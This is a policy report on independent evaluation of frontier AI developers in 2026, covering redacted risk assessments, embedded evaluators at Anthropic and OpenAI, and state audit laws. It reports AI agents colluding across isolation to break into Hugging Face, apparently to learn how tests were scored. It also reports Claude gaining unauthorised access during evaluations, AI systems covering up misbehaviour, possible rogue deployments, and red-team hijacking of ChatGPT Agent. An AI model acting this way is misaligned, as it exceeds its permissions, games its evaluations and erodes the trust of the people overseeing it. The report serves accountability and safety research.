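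METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's text, and did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

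ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy and what new precautions it was taking.

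McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a leading company doubled its pace would help its rivals. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the redactions, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR could tell readers in the pilot review that almost nothing important was missing, but in November it told them that a great deal was, so they had to rely much more on METR's judgment.

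Another possible remedy, besides a public account of the evidence, is to let legislators or regulators read the full 100-page report. They could then check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's methods to its competitors. thezvi, who wanted fewer redactions, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

The November finding also had clearer potential consequences than the one in May, because Anthropic had planned precautions for when it reached the threshold. A finding that it had plausibly reached the threshold puts pressure on the company to show that those precautions are in place. But Anthropic still judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and METR cannot make it change its answer.

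### The Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviews one company's argument, that company controls the evidence and, to varying degrees, the published text. METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered the AI agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop one.

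The procedure had several stages.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text in which they reason. It also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.
2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could ask METR to anonymise a fact instead of removing it.
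4. METR wrote the public report.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but it did not need their approval.

The companies could restrict the private facts in the report, but they had no right to block it or approve its conclusions. This gave METR more independence than it had in its May review of Anthropic, when the company could veto the entire text. METR also chose to review a period of time instead of waiting for a company to release a model, and it planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

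METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

The biggest concession was that any company could leave for any reason before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public. A company could therefore have left because it disliked its private report. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. This is a serious weakness in a report on an industry, since the companies with the worst findings would have the strongest reason to leave.

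METR also disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without any note.

METR acknowledged that it had made these concessions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It said this had influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It had pushed back on relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' safety or abilities.

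Some of this is ordinary editorial caution, since any careful author would drop a claim that was hard to defend and beside the point. Avoiding comparisons is a more serious problem, because someone choosing between the four companies' products, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, would want to know which had the weakest monitoring. METR stood by its conclusions despite these influences, and readers have no particular reason to think the conclusions were wrong.

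METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wanted future assessments, by METR or anyone else, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Investigating what went wrong

Risk reports mostly cover what might happen. In July 2026, outsiders had an actual incident to investigate, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

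On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR was interested in AI "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A conventional security investigator would want to know how an intruder got in and what it took. METR also wanted to know why agents had taken sophisticated actions against people's intentions. The proposal set out the questions a thorough external investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings.

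METR had a chance to apply these ideas almost at once. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published reports on the attack. METR described its report as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying more to work out how the evaluation would score them than to steal the answers.

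The July proposal was meant to obtain findings like that last one. Investigators could not have established it from a record of which systems the agents entered alone. They also had to examine how the agents reasoned and what they told one another. The motive matters for prevention too. If agents attack outside systems to learn how a test will score them, a developer has to look at how it trains and rewards them as well as at its network security. But METR described the work as brief, so readers should not treat it as the thorough investigation METR had proposed four weeks earlier. Inferring a motive from a model's written reasoning is also less certain than counting messages.

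An outside investigation can help before the outsiders start work. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them with an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered that this search had missed some transcripts. They then found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

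Anthropic then searched far more widely. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. No team of people could have read so many transcripts, but relying on AI for this is risky. Anthropic's earlier, narrower search had seemed good enough until the company had to prepare the evidence for someone else.

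Evaluators can cause incidents as well as investigate them. All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

The fourth incident also weakens one of METR's earlier reasons for reassurance. In March, METR had become more confident because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The fourth incident involved an early version of that model. It happened during an evaluation before the public release, so METR's statement about public use was accurate, but Anthropic did not know about the incident for about seven months. An absence of known incidents is good evidence only if someone would have noticed any that occurred, and METR had been recommending better incident tracking to Anthropic since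 the pilot review.

Incidents will be harder to investigate if models conceal what they have done. In October METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect the tools that record AI activity as carefully as they protect critical security systems. If those records are incomplete, an outsider with full access to them could still reach the wrong conclusion.

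On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident, similar patterns across the industry, and how to anticipate the next incident. Unlike METR, the Senate can write laws and demand documents.

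## September to November 2026: Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic straight away, whatever its competitors did, to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *We must slow the pace*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

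Both companies were under pressure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an evaluator working inside a developer can watch a model take shape in training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. Evaluators could use this access to answer some questions that tests of a finished model can't. METR had concluded in June that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could settle whether a model had learned to avoid detection.

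The evaluators and the companies still had to agree on terms, and they found it especially hard to agree on publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some information can be both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, a record of how efficient a company's training has become would interest its rivals, but also shows how fast its models are likely to improve.

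On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own scheme the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let outsiders see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

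Anthropic is developing three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their work, but they may challenge the redactions publicly.
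3. Evaluators in the third tier have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second tier.

SecureBio began in the first tier. It had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

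A new evaluator can therefore start with a small project and earn Anthropic's trust. That is sensible when the evaluator will handle secrets, but Anthropic decides who moves up from the first tier. An evaluator that hopes for better access has a reason not to annoy the company in its first review, and Anthropic can refuse to let it publish that review. A favourable report from the first tier therefore deserves more caution than one from an evaluator that could have published an unfavourable report without permission.

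### METR's team at Anthropic

METR was the first evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

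Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts three kinds of information: customer data, legally privileged material such as advice from the company's lawyers, and model architecture, which is the design of the model. CNA describes all three as off limits to METR. An earlier CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and UA.News instead list them among the subjects that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. Redaction would be much better for METR, because it could still use information that it wasn't allowed to publish. This matters most for architecture, since a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

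Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can only require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In METR's review of Anthropic's automated research in May, by contrast, Anthropic had the right to block publication entirely.

METR published its heavily redacted assessment on 5 November under different terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, according to Scripps News.

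Much of what Anthropic removed in November does not obviously fall under customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If Anthropic keeps to those categories, the embedded team should be able to publish considerably more. A report by that team on the same subject would be a good test of how narrow the categories are in practice.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR's working conditions may be similar, but its legal position is very different. Anthropic invited METR in, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, who work for an authority with legal powers over it.

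### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, Accenture, on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture is a consulting company with about 799,000 people. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards, trying to make models misbehave, and assessing their alignment. In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

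Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described this as money for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The money is therefore for more than evaluating Claude. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it does this because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments.

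Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and have them help Accenture's clients adopt it. The companies also planned to develop and sell products together, starting with one that helps businesses use AI in software development. Accenture called Anthropic one of its select strategic partners and agreed to give tens of thousands of its programmers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei said this would be Anthropic's largest deployment.

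On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions for an evaluation organisation:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

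Accenture does not appear to meet the second condition. It sells services built on Claude, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. US regulators treat such a shared interest as a threat to a financial auditor's independence, even if the auditor is honest. Anthropic's October post says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

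Accenture would probably reply that it is too large to depend on one client. An investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* reports that Accenture made a similar training deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, a week before the one with Anthropic. Working with both companies makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to reassure its clients about AI in general.

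Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence too, objecting that it has links with people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, and Anthropic said METR would pay for its embedded work itself. Personal ties can still influence judgment, and the three conditions in the open letter don't address them. But such ties are a weaker conflict of interest than a joint business that sells the product being evaluated.

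### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff it calls embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive source code, saved versions of models from partway through training, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. They may also talk with the researchers and engineers responsible. OpenAI made a separate agreement with each organisation, and the terms differ considerably.

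#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
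- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's work here is closer to an audit than most earlier evaluations, because Apollo is checking specific claims about what happened inside a company. It is still not an audit, because there is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough to accept each claim.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other subjects, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold information from the team for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

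OpenAI approves a list of employees the assessors may speak with. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for logs that prove it, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

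The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. But it is most restrictive when an employee knows about something that left no written record. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore important, because an unexplained refusal would at least look bad for OpenAI, though readers might not learn what the engineer had said.

#### Transluce

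Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. They want to know how well these evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. It will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can use some of its own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what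 OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and temporary office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, whereas OpenAI's 2025 contracts required evaluators to submit every publication for written approval. OpenAI will still receive the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

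Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This is a major restriction, because evaluators work inside a company partly to find problems before a model reaches the public. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model, the public might never learn about it.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can go to the committee directly.

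#### METR and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. METR will be able to test versions of the model from different points in the run, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR chooses its own priorities within the run and may find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

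OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, a broad survey of misalignment. The two organizations have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which is fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main job is to help OpenAI rather than to tell the public how well OpenAI is doing.

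thezvi also cites a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence. But a company that a developer has tried to buy is in an awkward position to judge that developer, since another offer might follow.

### How the terms compare

Apollo and Transluce have more detailed terms than OpenAI's other two assessors, so theirs are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

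| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff on an approved list; OpenAI must be involved in other conversations | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
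| Possible redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Who receives the findings | The public | The public, in two reports | The public, and a board committee in full |

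METR can examine Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, while its work at OpenAI starts with one training run. Because the evaluator is the same, METR's general competence or trustworthiness can't explain the difference, but staffing might: METR may not have had enough people free to do the same work at both companies.

### Was this what Altman promised?

Transluce says in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Critics mostly made the same point about the programme as a whole.

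In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either, whereas an ordinary employee can read them and talk to colleagues.

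Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for controlling too much of what the assessors investigate and for giving some assessors much more time and access than others. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. Mother Jones also quotes METR's view that an outside evaluator should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

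The differences between the agreements are easier to defend than the limits on access, because a team that checks the quality of alignment tests needs different material from one that studies a model's internals. Identical terms might give some teams access they didn't need.

thezvi raised a more serious omission. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei's pledge put this task first, and Altman had promised to do the same. Apollo could find that a model never attempted subversion, for instance, and still not know whether OpenAI had skipped a required safety review.

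OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

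These are reasonable defences of the agreements as a pilot. Outsiders may find serious problems in training records that no earlier evaluator could read. But a lack of industry standards doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't let an assessor read its Slack messages or talk freely with its staff, especially as Anthropic had encouraged its own staff to share information with METR a month earlier.

OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord it signed on 29 September. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly meet those commitments, but noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still welcomed the work and hoped it would lead to the access Altman had promised. Transluce expects broader access in its follow-up, but has not finalised the details with OpenAI.

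### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. He took no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The three researchers later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They argued that the agreements' structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it doesn't want outsiders to find. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left OpenAI, external evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in their access to safety information. He said he asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

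The stated reason and Balesni's account could both be true, since an employee can have a good point about a company's promises and also break its confidentiality rules. "Inappropriate sharing" could mean anything from handing over valuable trade secrets to answering an evaluator's question too frankly, so what the researchers shared matters a great deal.

Whatever the three employees did, their dismissals may make others more cautious, a chilling effect that thezvi worries about. An employee on the approved list may know that a conversation is permitted without knowing how much they can safely say, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders. Apollo's interviews depend on employees feeling able to volunteer bad news. OpenAI could help by telling staff clearly what they may discuss and promising not to punish them for it.

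### Enough people and enough money?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He supported the arrangement, but said that employee-level access would give the team so many internal reviews, training records and incident reports that it would spend much of its time keeping up with them and would miss things. He thought Anthropic's comparison with banking weakened its case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

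METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, or nearly 30 weeks of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used that time to answer one group of related questions and was still substantially uncertain. At that rate, a team of six could complete about ten such assessments a year if it did nothing else.

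Apollo has six people and four months for four claims, or about 26 person-weeks per claim. This is close to what METR needed at Anthropic, so the plan looks realistic. But the work covers only subversion, and a full examination of OpenAI would also have to cover its security, its safeguards against misuse and how it makes decisions.

Evaluators can use AI to read more material, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation, where three researchers had six days on site. The researchers warned in their report that the AI agents they relied on had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Evaluators who depend on AI to find AI misbehaviour also have to check that their tools don't miss the same things as the developer's tools.

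Money is probably a less serious constraint for METR. Its recent commitments of about $71 million would cover several years of even an AAL-3 audit of one company, by Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, so METR could probably afford to do much more than it does now. But even with that money, it can't quickly hire experienced researchers, whom AI companies also want.

Evaluators with less money may not be able to afford a long assignment unless they accept payment from developers, which makes them dependent on the companies they assess. A pooled fund would help, especially if the developers didn't also choose which evaluators received the money.

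### Who decides on a release

None of the published terms gives an evaluator a say in release decisions. METR can publish a warning about a model even if Anthropic objects, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing the model. In its announcement with Accenture, Anthropic said that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility.

OpenAI's assessors are in the same position. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, but it can't use this procedure to veto a launch. Transluce's planned follow-up in 2027 would include information on how OpenAI uses evaluation results in its release decisions. Transluce could then tell whether OpenAI had taken a poor result seriously, though it still wouldn't take part in the decision.

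An embedded evaluator may still have more influence than one who tests a model just before launch. If METR finds during training that a model is learning to cheat, OpenAI can fix the problem more easily, before it has promised customers a release date. Goodfire's findings may lead to changes even sooner because they go straight to the researchers who train the models, though OpenAI decides what to do in both cases.

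The companies also entered these arrangements voluntarily. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation on frontier AI, including embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would make it much harder for a company to end evaluators' access after a report it disliked.

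## 2026: What governments require, and who can block a model

By autumn 2026, several US states had passed laws about outside checks on AI, but none let an evaluator or auditor block a model's release. The European Commission does not approve AI models before release, but it can demand that a company withdraw one from the EU market. Most other government arrangements depend on the developer's consent or carry at most a fine.

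### Testing by government institutes

In November 2023, Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its US counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

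OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the institutes could do in practice. In May 2025 UK AISI began trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users for misuse
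- the option of switching off some safeguards in order to test the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. It wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, improving enforcement and retraining some of its filters. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end.

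CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

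These results improved OpenAI's products, but they did not determine whether the company could sell them. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it after the release, when customers were already using the flawed version. OpenAI also chose which cases to describe, and in all of them it agreed that something needed fixing.

OpenAI describes no procedure for handling an institute's objection to a release. Neither institute is a regulator, and a voluntary agreement does not give them legal power to delay a launch. An institute that thought a model was too dangerous could warn the developer, alert other parts of its government, or, if the agreement allowed, publish its findings. The developer could still release the model, but ignoring the institute would be a bigger political risk than ignoring a private evaluator, because the government would know about the warning if something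 later went wrong.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

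Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. They fear it will devalue independent verification. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors, which it linked to the accord, partly support this concern, since none of the assessors audits the company's internal controls.

### Approved evaluators that nobody has to hire

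California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who check AI but do not require anyone to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, under which the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an organisation can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) and on what grounds it can lose that status. Those grounds include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

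The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can reach conclusions free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from those companies if the payment does not depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

The law states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The agency must also announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

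An audit may still help a company in court. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, an auditor's use of one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court would decide how much weight to give the audit. For example, if a hospital sued the developer of a model that gave dangerous advice, the developer could point to an audit, but the hospital could reply that the auditor had only looked at cybersecurity.

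The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, who must join it by 2029. According to CalMatters' summary, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in an audit of it. An auditor also may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would test this rule if Accenture ever carried out a covered audit of Claude. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

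In his office's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, presented the law as a response to inaction in Washington. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who sees the two laws as groundwork for compulsory audits and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". So far, though, California has placed the new duties on auditors, not developers.

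Connecticut is trying something similar on a smaller scale. According to Kalkar and colleagues, HB 5222, a law of May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI systems against risk standards the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

A legal benefit gives companies a reason to volunteer for a check, but also to look for an easy one. Connecticut limits this by setting the risk standards itself. Ohio's proposed voluntary licence would instead let each IVO choose the risks it assesses, making verified products harder to compare. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

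### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went much further in July 2026 when it enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. Earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

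#### Who needs an audit, and of what

The audit requirement applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a model above the same computing threshold must publish some information about it and report serious incidents, but does not need an audit.

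Covered developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after that date.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. Under that section, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The risks in question are those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must explain, among other things:

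- how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities
- how it reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it protects unreleased model weights
- how it uses third parties to assess risks
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The developer chooses the thresholds, so a clean report would not show that they were strict enough. But an auditor could find that the company had skipped a review it promised to do before a launch. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers that.

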